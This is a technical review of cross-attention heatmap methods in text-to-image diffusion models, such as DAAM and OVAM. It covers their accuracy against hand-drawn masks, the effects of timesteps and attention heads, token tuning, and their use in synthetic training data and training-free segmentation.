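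Park and colleagues' more interesting result comes from a single image, generated from the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", which shows both a live mouse and a computer mouse. DAAM's heatmap for "mouse" covers both. For the same word, the heatmap from the 30 attention heads most relevant to animals covers only the animal, and the one from the 30 most relevant to electronics covers only the device, so DAAM's sum had merged two separate patterns. One example can't show how often this works, but it suggests that selecting heads can help show how the model has interpreted an ambiguous word, which would be useful even if the gain in mIoU is small.

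### Timesteps

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also varied the timesteps, using a single one, the first several or the last several. Like Tang and colleagues, they got the best scores from using all the timesteps. With their tuned vectors, however, maps from timestep 12 alone, near the middle of a 30-step run, worked about as well.

Ordinary words may not need every timestep either. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues rebuilt Attn2Mask, a method by Ryota Yoshihashi and colleagues that uses only timestep 50 of 100. It scored 68.7 on the simple prompts and 55.0 on the captions. The full sum, refined with the same edge adjustment and no self-attention, scored 68.4 and 50.7. The two methods used different thresholds and numbers of timesteps, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that one well-chosen timestep can work about as well as the full sum.

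A likely reason is that the maps settle early. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) measures how much the maps change from one timestep to the next, averaged over 1,000 COCO captions, and finds that they converge within 5 to 10 timesteps. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024), maps from Stable Diffusion 1.5 resemble the object's final shape early in the run. If most of the later maps are similar, adding more changes the heatmap very little.

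According to *D-Fusion* (2025), maps from the early timesteps locate objects poorly because the layout is still forming, those from the middle timesteps locate them precisely, and those from the late timesteps shift to details such as a cat's face. This fits the good results from the middle of the run. A bright face in the heatmap for "cat" may therefore come mostly from the last timesteps, after the model has already placed the cat.

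The choice of attention heads seems to depend less on the timestep. In 2024, Park and colleagues computed separate relevance vectors for each of the 50 timesteps and found almost the same pattern throughout, so one selection should work for the whole run. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) reports that attention heads specialise across timesteps. Maliha and Hougen removed one word at a time from a prompt, kept the seed fixed and measured how the words' contributions changed in each head. Both results could be true, because a head might match animal words best throughout a run and still respond more strongly to a missing word at some timesteps.

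To see what a sum over timesteps leaves out, Xiao and Legrady saved a DAAM map for every timestep. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 60 prompts, 16 seeds per prompt and 30 timesteps. For each map, they divided the values by their total, so that they added up to 1, and computed the entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the word's attention at one pixel. High entropy means that the attention is spread out. For a map with four cells, an even spread gives 1.39, and putting everything in one cell gives 0. Entropy doesn't show where the attention is, however. The maps [0.5, 0.5, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 0.5, 0.5] both have an entropy of 0.69, although they have no bright cell in common. Xiao and Legrady therefore also measured the difference between each map and the next.

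For the prompt "a bird on a branch", attention was broad at first and moved a lot between timesteps. The changes became smaller in the middle of the run, and the last timesteps mostly refined the existing pattern. Xiao and Legrady divide the run into four phases, but they fixed that number in advance to keep their interface consistent and don't claim that the phases apply to other models or sampling methods. The summed heatmaps can't show when the maps for two words differ most, but in a pilot study of the interface, the eight participants often placed the largest difference between "bird" and "branch" in the early to middle timesteps.

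Summing heatmaps over timesteps can show two words overlapping when they don't overlap at any single timestep. Suppose "bird" has all its attention in the left half of the image at one timestep and in the right half at the next, while "branch" does the opposite. Their summed heatmaps can be identical. Xiao and Legrady avoid this by comparing the words at a single timestep. At each pixel, they take the smaller of the two values to show where the words overlap, and subtract one value from the other to show which word has more attention.

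The timing of attention matters most when one concept in a prompt crowds out another. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) finds that attention to the weaker concept's word fades within the first few timesteps. A heatmap summed over timesteps might show that this word got little attention overall, but someone trying to restore the concept would also need to know that attention faded early, while the image could still be changed.

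## How well the heatmaps match hand-drawn masks

DAAM's heatmaps, which are a plain sum of attention over all layers, heads and timesteps, locate objects fairly well. In the main test, from 2023, its masks reached an mIoU of about 60 against hand-drawn ones. That is far better than marking the whole image, but worse than segmentation models do on the kinds of object they were trained to find. Later tests of the same method gave scores from 24 to 75. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the images and scoring methods, so a single figure for DAAM's accuracy means little without those details.

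### The 2023 test

Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0-base, the 512×512 version. Half came from COCO captions. For the other half, they randomly swapped nouns among the captions, which gives scenes the model is unlikely to have seen in training. If the heatmaps worked only for familiar scenes, the scores should drop on this set.

They then listed the countable nouns in each caption and used Photoshop to fill in the area of every one that appeared in the image. Two trained annotators split the work, one taking 180 images from each set and the other 320. Each image therefore has masks by only one person, and nobody measured how much two people would disagree about, for example, where a street ends. Other researchers can check the dataset for the ordinary captions, which Tang and colleagues offer as a download.

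DAAM made a mask for each noun, and the mIoU is the average over all pairs of computed and hand-drawn masks. Tang and colleagues report two averages for each set, one for only the objects from the 80 classes that COCO labels, such as cats and cakes, and one for all the nouns.

Several other methods segmented the same images. Mask R-CNN, QueryInst and Mask2Former are detectors trained on photographs with labelled masks for the 80 classes. CLIPSeg was also trained on labelled masks, but it segments whatever an input phrase describes. PiCIE + H and STEGO learned to group pixels without labels. The simplest baseline is a mask that covers the whole image.

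| Method | COCO captions, 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 80.4 | 26.9 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| QueryInst | 81.2 | 27.1 | 83.6 | 25.5 |
| Mask2Former | 82.0 | 27.4 | 85.0 | 25.9 |
| CLIPSeg | 74.2 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 64.5 |
| Whole image | 21.7 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| PiCIE + H | 31.7 | 22.3 | 35.9 | 29.2 |
| STEGO | 42.0 | 61.3 | 38.2 | 56.6 |
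| DAAM, τ = 0.3 | 62.7 | 57.0 | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 62.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.5 | 59.6 | 55.9 | 60.0 | 57.1 |

If DAAM's mask and the hand-drawn mask have the same area, a score of 60 (an IoU of 0.6) means that they share three quarters of that area. DAAM's mask then has a quarter of its area outside the object and leaves a quarter of the object uncovered.

### What the comparisons are worth

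At τ = 0.4, DAAM leads the whole-image mask by 38 to 41 points in every column, which is the clearest result. The heatmaps therefore contain a lot of information about where things are, even though the model had no training on object masks.

DAAM scores slightly higher on the swapped captions than on the ordinary ones, by 2.0 points for the 80 classes and 3.4 for all nouns. This doesn't show that it handles strange scenes better, because the objects in the swapped set were larger and probably easier. The whole-image score, which is the fraction of the picture that the average object covers, rises by 3.1 and 3.4 points. The annotators also masked only the objects that appeared, so any noun that Stable Diffusion failed to draw was left out of the test. Still, DAAM's lead over the whole-image mask is about the same in both sets, which supports Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the heatmaps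 keep working on unusual combinations.

On the 80 classes, the three detectors beat DAAM by 18 to 20 points. On all nouns, DAAM beats them by 31 to 37 points, mostly because the detectors have no labels for nouns outside those classes, such as "street". When those nouns are included, Mask2Former's score on the ordinary captions falls from 82.0 to 27.4, which is 33% of its original score. Mask R-CNN and QueryInst also keep 33% of theirs. We would expect this if a third of the nouns belonged to the 80 classes and the detectors scored zero on the rest.

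DAAM's lead on all nouns is 22 to 28 points in the published text, which doesn't match the published table. That range roughly matches the table in the preprint by Tang and colleagues, which used only 100 images per set, so the sentence is probably left over from the preprint.

If a third of the nouns are in the 80 classes, as estimated, and those nouns averaged 62.8 while all nouns averaged 58.8, the other two thirds must have averaged about 57. DAAM therefore scores only about 6 points lower on nouns outside the 80 classes. This is better evidence that it works for a wide range of nouns than its lead over detectors that could not recognize those nouns.

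CLIPSeg is a fairer comparison because it also receives the noun and only has to find the matching area. It scores higher than DAAM in all four columns, by 11.4 and 8.2 points on the ordinary captions and by 14.2 and 2.3 on the swapped ones. By the same kind of estimate, DAAM may be slightly ahead on swapped nouns outside the 80 classes, at about 61 to CLIPSeg's 58. DAAM has the advantage of using numbers from the network that drew the picture, while CLIPSeg uses only the finished image, but only CLIPSeg was trained on labelled masks.

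DAAM draws a mask for a noun it is given even when the object is missing from the picture. That would be a serious fault in a detector, but it doesn't affect the scores here because the test supplies only nouns for objects that are present. The scores therefore measure how well DAAM outlines an object known to be in the picture, not whether it can tell that an object is missing.

The STEGO results are harder to interpret. STEGO beats DAAM on all nouns in the ordinary captions, 61.3 to 58.8, but trails by 20.8 points on the 80 classes. Those two scores imply that STEGO scored about 71 on the nouns outside the 80 classes, which is surprisingly high for a method that learned without labels. The equivalent figure for CLIPSeg is about 63. STEGO sorts pixels into unnamed groups, so someone has to match the groups to nouns, and Tang and colleagues don't explain how they did this. If they used the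 hand-drawn masks to choose the best match, STEGO had help that DAAM did not. Until that is clear, STEGO's scores are of little use for judging DAAM.

The choice of τ matters less. Tang and colleagues write that 0.4 works best throughout, but in their table 0.3 is slightly better for all nouns in the swapped captions, 62.6 to 62.2. The two settings never differ by more than 2 points. Raising τ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the score by 3 to 5 points.

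On the ordinary captions, DAAM and CLIPSeg both reached a pixel accuracy of 90%, and Mask2Former reached 85%. The average object covers only about a fifth of the picture, so if background pixels count, as they usually do, even an empty mask would be right for about 79% of the pixels. This would explain how Mask2Former could get 85% while failing on most of the nouns. The Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas, was 72 for CLIPSeg, 68 for DAAM and 30 for Mask2Former, the same order as the mIoU for all nouns.

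### Why other researchers get different scores

In 2024, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues ran the published DAAM code on Stable Diffusion 1.5, also with 30 timesteps and τ = 0.4. DAAM scored 66.2 on their simple prompts, which name a single object, and 48.4 on COCO captions. The 20 kinds of object they tested all belong to COCO's 80 classes, so the most comparable figure from Tang and colleagues is 62.8, about 14 points higher than the score on COCO captions.

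The two tests used different versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.5 and 2.0, which have different text encoders and weights. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues had three annotators, who labelled only the main object in each image and skipped images without a clear one, while Tang and colleagues masked every noun that appeared. Some captions in the later test don't contain the object's name, so Marcos-Manchón and colleagues adapted DAAM to produce a heatmap for the name anyway. That change can't explain the lower score, since DAAM got 48.7 when the name was in the caption and 48.1 when it wasn't.

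The two groups also average differently. Tang and colleagues compute an IoU for each mask and take the mean. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues add up the pixels from all the images for one kind of object, compute a single IoU from the totals, and then average the IoUs for the 20 kinds. Suppose a cat covers 100 units of area in one picture, and DAAM's mask covers 90 of them and nothing else, for an IoU of 0.9. In another picture, the cat covers 10 units, and the mask covers all of it plus 30 units of background, for an IoU of 0.25. The mean of the two IoUs is 0.58. Adding up the areas first gives a shared area of 100 and a combined area of 140, for an IoU of 0.71.

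Pooling the pixels gives large objects more weight. This probably helps DAAM, so pooling is unlikely to explain the lower score. The model, the restriction to one main object and the mix of objects are more likely explanations, but the two tests differ in too many ways to separate their effects.

The average of 48.4 also hides very large differences between objects. This table shows the IoU on COCO captions for 12 of the 20 kinds, for DAAM's masks and for masks that Marcos-Manchón and colleagues refined with self-attention and an edge adjustment:

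| Object | DAAM | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| Bus | 82.6 | 84.9 |
| Dog | 77.9 | 65.8 |
| Cow | 64.6 | 76.5 |
| Bird | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| Horse | 49.8 | 71.5 |
| Motorbike | 44.6 | 69.4 |
| Car | 42.8 | 47.5 |
| Bicycle | 33.8 | 64.3 |
| Boat | 31.9 | 51.9 |
| Aeroplane | 30.6 | 65.1 |
| Person | 22.7 | 19.7 |

DAAM would score very well on a test with many cats and buses and very poorly on one with many people. The low score for people is a particular problem because people appear in so many pictures. DAAM scored only 21.6 for people even when the caption contained the word "person", so the low score doesn't seem to be due to captions often saying "man" or "woman" instead.

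Scoring only the main object may partly explain the low score for people. If a heatmap for "person" covers everyone in a street scene but the annotator marked only one of them, the other people count as errors. However, DAAM reached 56.9 for people with the tuned vector from Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, so using the ordinary word probably also lowers the score. For cats, the tuned vector added less than a point.

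Refinement raises the average over all 20 kinds of object by almost 10 points, mostly through the self-attention step. Aeroplanes gain 34.5 points and bicycles 30.5, but cats lose 15.1 and dogs 12.1. When a paper compares its own refined masks with DAAM's unrefined ones, some of the difference may come from refinement rather than the heatmaps.

Since then, the scores have spread further in both directions. On pictures of a single animal, Park and colleagues (2026) got 75.4 for DAAM, using masks from an automatic tool instead of hand-drawn ones. *AnchorDiff* (2026) reports 27.1 with Stable Diffusion 2 and 24.5 with Stable Diffusion XL on a dataset designed around confusion between several concepts. The two models differ by less than 3 points there, while changing the pictures can move the score by tens of points. On real photographs, *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*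 (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports about 35 for DAAM and 15 for the whole-image mask.

The whole-image score of 15 means that the average object in those photographs covered 15% of the picture, compared with 21% in the images from Tang and colleagues. Smaller objects are harder to outline, so papers that report an mIoU without the whole-image score leave out the easiest way to judge how hard their pictures were.

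*AnchorDiff* also reports mean average precision, which usually reflects how well a heatmap ranks an object's pixels above the others, without a fixed cutoff. With Stable Diffusion 2, DAAM scores 71.0 on this measure but has an mIoU of only 27.1. The two numbers aren't on the same scale, but the large gap suggests that the heatmap often ranks pixels roughly correctly and that a good part of the error arises when a cutoff turns it into a mask.

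### Typical errors

Blurred edges are the most predictable error, because many of the maps in the sum are coarse. One cell of a 16×16 map is 32 pixels wide in the finished image. Suppose a mask covers an object completely but extends half a cell, or 16 pixels, too far on every side. This error lowers the IoU more for smaller objects. For a square object 300 pixels wide, the IoU is 300²/332², or 0.82. For one 100 pixels wide it is 0.57, and for one 30 pixels wide it is 0.23.

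Thin shapes have a similar problem because they have a lot of edge for their area. This may be why bicycles and aeroplanes score so low before refinement and gain so much from it. A blurred mask of a bicycle fills in the gaps in the frame, and an aeroplane's wings are narrow compared with a cell. *Dense Text-to-Image Generation with Attention Modulation* (2023) describes the same limit in a method that changes the attention scores to make an image follow a user-drawn layout. The method fails to reproduce details such as the shape of leaves, which the paper attributes to the coarseness of the attention layers.

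Attention-based masks can miss very small objects entirely. In 2026, Meng and colleagues compared masks from several diffusion models, and all of them missed a small person in one complex scene. They suggest that the cause may be the model's compression of the image into a latent, or that small objects are too rare in the training data. If compression is the cause, it would limit any method that uses the U-Net's attention, however the method combines the layers.

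Masks also spill into the surroundings. When Park and colleagues overlaid DAAM's heatmaps on generated animals, they circled places where the heatmap was bright outside the animal or too dark on it. Kong and colleagues give a reason to expect both errors. Parts of the background can help identify an object, as a vapour trail does for an aeroplane, and some parts of an object, such as a face, are more informative than others. A mask that includes the vapour trail scores lower, even if the word influenced how the trail was generated.

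A bright face can also remove the rest of the animal from the mask, because the cutoff depends on the brightest pixel. Suppose a cat's face reaches 1.0 in the heatmap, its back 0.35, and the sofa next to it 0.32. With τ = 0.4, the mask contains only the face. Lowering τ to 0.3 adds the back, but also the sofa. Only a τ between 0.32 and 0.35 would include the back without the sofa, and that range would be different in the next picture.

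Anyone who trains on these masks has to allow for such mistakes. *Exploring Limits of Diffusion-Synthetic Training with Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Yoshihashi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2023) treats masks from Stable Diffusion's attention as labels that may be wrong. Its training method relies fully on a label only where the attention is strong enough compared with the average over the area assigned to that object. Elsewhere it uses co-training, in which models learn from each other's predictions. The cutoff adapts to each object because a fixed one could discard large parts of an object that the mask had outlined correctly.

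## Heatmaps for words that were not in the prompt

DAAM can only make heatmaps for words in the prompt, because it copies scores that the model computes while generating the image. This is a problem for anyone who wants masks of all the people in a set of images, since many captions contain "man" or "woman" instead of "person", or don't mention the people at all. In 2024, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues introduced Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps (OVAM), which can produce a heatmap for any word.

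They also found that an object's ordinary name often locates it poorly. When they replaced the name with a vector tuned on one hand-drawn mask, DAAM's mIoU on images generated from COCO captions rose from 48.4 to 66.1, although the images and the U-Net's features stayed the same. Segmentation models trained only on synthetic images with masks made from attention usually do much worse on real photographs than models trained on real photographs.

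### Comparing the image with a second text

OVAM saves the image queries while the model generates the image, and later compares them with keys from a second text, which Marcos-Manchón and colleagues call the attribution prompt. To find the mouth in the image made from "monkey with hat walking", it does the following:

1. It generates the image as usual and saves the queries from each cross-attention layer at each timestep.
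2. It encodes an attribution prompt containing "mouth" with the model's own text encoder.
3. It turns the new token vectors into keys, using the weights that each layer normally applies to the prompt.
4. It compares these keys with the saved queries, applies the softmax and takes the column of scores for "mouth".
5. It enlarges the maps and adds them up, as DAAM does.

In symbols, the heatmap for token k of the attribution prompt is

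D_{X,k}(X′) = Σ_{i, t, h} resize( A_{h,k}(Q_{i,t}, K′_i) )

where X is the encoded prompt that produced the image, X′ is the encoded attribution prompt, and i, t and h are the layer, timestep and attention head. Q_{i,t} holds the saved queries, K′_i holds the keys that layer i computes from X′, and A is the usual softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d).

If the two texts are the same, X′ = X and each layer computes the same keys as it did during generation. The scores are therefore the same ones that DAAM copies, and OVAM's heatmap differs from DAAM's only in how the scores are enlarged. OVAM uses bilinear interpolation, which averages the four nearest cells instead of 16.

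OVAM never uses the second text's values, so that text doesn't affect the image, and one saved run can supply heatmaps for any number of words. The original prompt still affects the heatmaps, because each cross-attention layer changes the features that later layers use to compute their queries. The heatmap for "mouth" therefore shows where features shaped by the monkey prompt match that word.

Like DAAM, OVAM had almost the same average score on the COCO captions whether or not the caption contained the object's name. The difference was larger for some objects. Aeroplanes scored 24 points higher without the name in the caption, and horses scored 8 points lower. All of these pictures contained the object, but OVAM, like DAAM, produces a mask even for something that isn't in the picture, which matters more when the user can enter any word.

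*Dataset Diffusion* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2023) had already computed attention maps from a separate text. It appended the names of the wanted objects to the image's prompt, then computed the maps from a text with only those names, so that the other words in the caption took no share of the attention. OVAM does not need the names in the image's prompt. *FA-Seg* (2025) also uses a second text, but for real photographs. That text lists all the candidate objects, and one run produces a map for each of them.

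### Tuning a token on one mask

Since the second text can be chosen freely, one option is to use a better name for the object. The labels in PASCAL VOC, a set of real photographs with masks for 20 kinds of object, include "diningtable" and "tvmonitor". Stillger, Hasecke and Meisen (2024) changed these to "table" and "monitor" when they used OVAM in *Principal Component Clustering for Semantic Segmentation in Synthetic Data Generation*.

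Marcos-Manchón and colleagues instead let an optimizer adjust the vector that the text encoder produces for the name. They call this token optimization, and did it separately for each of the 20 kinds of object. For a bird, it works like this:

1. They generate one image from "A photograph of a bird" and mark the bird by hand.
2. They encode the same prompt and keep only two vectors, one for "bird" and one for the start token, which tends to get high scores in the background.
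3. OVAM computes a heatmap for each vector. The softmax now divides each position's attention between these two alone.
4. A loss function measures how far the bird heatmap is from the hand-drawn mask, and how far the background heatmap is from the rest of the image.
5. Gradient descent changes both vectors slightly to reduce the loss, and the process returns to step 3, for 500 rounds in all.

The loss is binary cross-entropy, which for one pixel is

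−g log p − (1 − g) log(1 − p)

where g is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and p is the heatmap's value there on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel on the bird adds 0.11 to the loss if its value is 0.9, but 2.30 if its value is 0.1.

Each vector has 768 entries, so the optimizer adjusts only 1,536 numbers and does not change the U-Net. This takes less than a minute on one GPU. Each round needs only one backward pass because all the pixels contribute to a single loss, unlike the per-pixel gradients that Tang and colleagues rejected for DAAM. *SLiMe* (2023) had already tuned text vectors against one image and its mask for segmentation a year earlier.

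Marcos-Manchón and colleagues then used the tuned vectors on new images, with OVAM and with four other methods. Two of these, Grounded Diffusion and DatasetDM, add a module trained to draw masks. The OVAM row includes refinement with self-attention and an edge adjustment. The scores are mIoU:

| Method | Simple prompts, name | Simple prompts, tuned vector | COCO captions, name | COCO captions, tuned vector |
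|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | 66.2 | 79.7 | 48.4 | 66.1 |
| Attn2Mask | 68.7 | 81.9 | 55.0 | 66.1 |
| OVAM | 70.4 | 82.5 | 58.2 | 69.2 |
| DatasetDM | 80.3 | 80.6 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| Grounded Diffusion | 62.1 | 86.6 | 50.2 | 73.3 |

OVAM's lead over DAAM comes entirely from refinement, because without it the two methods get the same scores. The tuned vectors help both. Grounded Diffusion gains the most, probably because some of the names were a poor match for what its module had learned. (The abstract gives its starting score as 52.1, but the results table gives 62.1, which fits the reported gain of 24.5 points.) DatasetDM's score hardly changes, since it also relies on features other than attention.

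For DAAM, both scores in each pair come from the same images, the same queries and the same sum. A good part of the error with ordinary names must therefore come from how the method searches the features, because the features contain enough information for a much better mask. The effect of self-attention supports this. On the COCO captions, adding self-attention raised the score by 6.6 points with ordinary names but by only 0.2 with tuned vectors, so it had mostly been compensating for a poor match between the name and the object.

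Besides the name, the number of vectors sharing the attention also changed. The ordinary heatmaps divide attention among all the tokens of a sentence, including special tokens, while the tuned ones divide it between two vectors. Meng and colleagues found that the special tokens' large and uneven share distorts the words' scores. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also raised τ from 0.4 to 0.8. The higher threshold makes sense with two vectors, because a pixel that matches both equally well scores 0.5, which would pass a cutoff of 0.4 even if the brightest pixel reached 1. Testing the two vectors at the higher threshold before tuning them would show how much of the gain comes from the tuning.

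A tuned vector also no longer represents the user's word. It starts as the vector for "bird", but nothing in the loss keeps it close to that, and there may be no text for which CLIP would produce it. It can also reflect the choices of whoever drew the mask, such as whether a saddle counts as part of a horse. The tuned vector is better for making masks of people, since DAAM outlines them much more accurately with it. But the ordinary heatmap is the one that shows how Stable Diffusion relates the word "person" to a picture, even though it is a bad mask.

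Tuning also makes OVAM less flexible, since every new kind of object needs its own annotated image. It could still be worthwhile in a field with few terms. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a related idea to X-rays, tuning the vectors for body parts so that attention falls on the location the prompt specifies.

### Training segmentation models on the masks

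Drawing masks by hand is slow, so a generator that supplies both images and masks could save a lot of work. To test this, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues generated images from 20,000 COCO captions and used tuned vectors to mask the main object in each one. They removed the 30% of images that matched the object's name least well according to CLIP, along with any image whose mask covered less than 5% or more than 95% of the picture. This left 13,484 images, on which they trained segmentation models. The test used real photographs from PASCAL VOC, and the scores are again mIoU:

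| Model and backbone | Synthetic only | All 11,500 real images | Synthetic, then 5,000 real | Synthetic, then all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 70.5 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | 53.5 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 83.8 |

The backbone is the part of the model that extracts features from the image. Models trained only on synthetic images score 12 to 29 points lower than those trained on real ones, and the stronger models lose the most. Both versions of Mask2Former got an IoU of 0 for televisions, possibly because each training image has a mask for only one kind of object. If an image of a living room has a mask for the sofa but not the television, the model may learn to treat televisions as background.

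Adding the synthetic images to all the real ones helps, but not by much. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues report an improvement of up to 6.9% relative to the original score. UPerNet gains 3.8 points, and Mask2Former gains 0.8 or 1.0.

They also conclude that synthetic images can make up for halving the real data, because the scores with 5,000 real images match those with all 11,500. To support this, they would need a score for 5,000 real images without synthetic ones, which their table doesn't include. *SeeDiff* (Park, Jo and Baik, 2025) reports that Mask2Former with Swin-B scores 83.4 in that setting and 84.3 with all the real images. If halving the real data lowers the score by only about a point, there was very little loss for the synthetic images to make up.

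*SeeDiff* also gives more encouraging results for synthetic data. Its masks start from cross-attention and spread to the rest of the object through self-attention. Training on 60,000 of its synthetic images alone gave 79.6 with Swin-B, less than 5 points below real data, but only 62.6 with ResNet-50, where real data gave 77.3. Adding 5,000 real images raised the Swin-B score to 88.8, 5.4 points above the score for those real images alone. The benefit of synthetic data evidently depends heavily on the model trained on it. *R&D* (2026) likewise finds that synthetic images can't replace real ones, but that training on them before real images improves results.

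Poor masks explain part of the gap. In a smaller test, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues trained UPerNet on 1,000 synthetic images, and it scored 27.5 on PASCAL VOC with DAAM's masks and 32.5 with masks from the tuned vectors. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger effect when they refined their masks with self-attention, which raised the trained model's score from 44.8 to 61.0. Their best model still scored 64.8, compared with 79.9 for real data. On COCO's 80 classes, it scored 34.2, compared with 54.9 for real data.

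*JoDiffusion* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes inaccuracies in attention-derived masks to errors in matching text to image features and to the low resolution of those features. The model instead generates each image and its mask together. Mask2Former with ResNet-50 scored 74.5 on PASCAL VOC when trained only on these generated pairs, compared with 57.4 to 60.2 when trained on data from three methods that use attention and 77.3 when trained on real data. However, the generator had to learn from real images with hand-drawn masks, so this approach still needs an annotated dataset, which it can then extend.

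The content of the images matters too. In *What Makes Synthetic Data Effective in Image Segmentation*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) labelled all their synthetic images with one model, trained on real data, so that labelling differences could not affect the comparison. They then trained segmentation models on the images and tested them on real street photographs. Models trained on crowded scenes scored 5 to 6 points higher than those trained on simple ones, and sharper detail added another 1.6 points. Prompts such as "A photograph of a bird" give clean heatmaps but may produce less useful training images.

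OVAM can also be used only to locate an object, while another model draws its outline. In *Unsupervised Class Generation to Expand Semantic Segmentation Datasets*, Montalvo, García-Martín and colleagues (2025) used it this way to add buses, trucks and trains to computer-generated driving scenes that lacked them. They generated pictures from specific prompts such as "school bus", then used OVAM to make a heatmap for the simpler word "bus". They used the heatmap to place a box around the vehicle, and Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, drew the mask from points inside the box. They pasted the cut-out vehicles into the driving scenes and trained a segmentation model on these scenes and unlabelled real photographs. On labelled real photographs, the model reached an average IoU of 51% for the new classes.

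This worked only because they threw out many of the masks. They rejected masks with ragged outlines and images in which the high-attention area filled more than 40% of the frame, since such images were probably close-ups or vehicle interiors. They had to generate 3,700 trains to get 2,000 usable ones. When they added unfiltered trains to one of the driving datasets, the model's IoU for trains was 0, compared with 29.7 with filtering, and its average IoU over all classes was lower than before they added any trains.

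## Segmenting images without training a segmentation model

A segmentation model gives every pixel of a picture a class, such as "cat" or "grass". It normally learns from many photographs with hand-drawn masks. Since 2023, researchers have built segmenters from the word heatmaps of image generators, with no training on masks. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 kinds of object, one of these methods reached an mIoU of 70.7 in 2026, compared with 84.3 for a trained model, but it relied on another AI system to list what was in each photograph.

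DAAM's test against hand-drawn masks used generated images and evaluated one word at a time. Segmenting a photograph adds two problems. Stable Diffusion did not generate the photograph, so there are no attention scores from its generation to reuse. Each pixel must also be assigned to one of several words, so the scores for different words, such as "cat" and "grass", must be comparable.

DAAM's heatmaps segment images poorly when each pixel goes to the word with the highest score. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PASCAL VOC with Stable Diffusion XL and found an mIoU of only 5.9. Each word's heatmap ranked the pixels fairly well, with a mean average precision of 75.7, but the scores of different words were not on the same scale.

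### From a photograph to attention scores

The simplest way to get attention scores for a photograph is to add noise to it. Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses the photograph into a latent z, and the program mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The number α_t sets the mixture, from an almost clean latent when it is near 1 to almost pure noise when it is near 0. The program passes the noisy latent and a text to the U-Net, which processes them as it would partway through generating an image. Its cross-attention layers compute scores for the text as usual. One pass is enough because the program doesn't have to produce a finished image.

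The amount of noise matters little. In *Diffusion Model is Secretly a Training-free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmenter*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried noise levels of 1, 50, 100 and 150 on Stable Diffusion's scale of 1,000. The mIoU stayed between 69.1 and 70.3 and was highest at level 100. Averaging the maps from all four levels gave 70.5.

Another way is inversion, which runs the generation process backwards to find the noise from which the model would redraw the photograph. This usually takes many small steps, because the errors of large ones add up. *FA-Seg* (2025) needs only one step towards the noise and one step back. It uses 2-Rectified Flow, a modified version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that follows a nearly straight path between noise and image. The method scored 64.0 on PASCAL VOC with this model, 58.9 with the ordinary version 1.5 and 51.8 with version 2.1. The ordinary models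 were not designed for such large steps, so these scores don't show that version 2.1 has worse heatmaps in general.

### Spreading scores across an object

Wang and colleagues call their method DiffSegmenter. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and works as follows:

1. BLIP, a model that writes captions, describes the photograph, and the program collects the nouns. CLIP separately compares the photograph with all the class names in the dataset. Any class that either model picks out becomes a candidate.
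2. For each candidate, the program writes a prompt with the class name and some descriptive words from BLIP, and gives the name's vector extra weight.
3. It runs the U-Net once on the noisy photograph with this prompt and collects the cross-attention maps for the name and the descriptive words.
4. It enlarges the maps to the same size and adds them up with a different weight for each grid size.
5. It spreads the scores across the object with the help of self-attention, and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.
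6. Each pixel gets the candidate with the highest score.

The weighted sum in step 4, for a class c, is

C_c = 0.3 · A_8 + 0.5 · A_16 + 0.1 · A_32 + 0.1 · A_64

where A_16, for example, is the map from the 16×16 grid. The two coarsest grids supply 80% of the total. Wang and colleagues set these weights by hand, after seeing that the coarse maps located objects best and the finer ones added detail.

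Even the weighted map tends to have holes. The heatmap for "dog" may be bright on the dog's face and dim on its back. Self-attention can fill such holes, because its scores are high between positions that belong to the same object. Step 5 multiplies the map by a table S of self-attention scores:

M_c = norm(S · C_c)

Each row of S holds one position's attention scores for all positions, and these scores sum to 1. The new score at a position is therefore an average of the old scores, weighted towards the positions most closely related to it. The last operation, norm, subtracts the lowest score and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest.

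Suppose a photograph had only three positions:

| Position | Score for "dog" | Self-attention to face, back, grass | After spreading | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Back | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.14 | 0 |

The back's new score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.43, most of which comes from the face. After rescaling, this becomes 0.71. Rescaling the original scores without self-attention would have given the back only 0.14, close to the grass.

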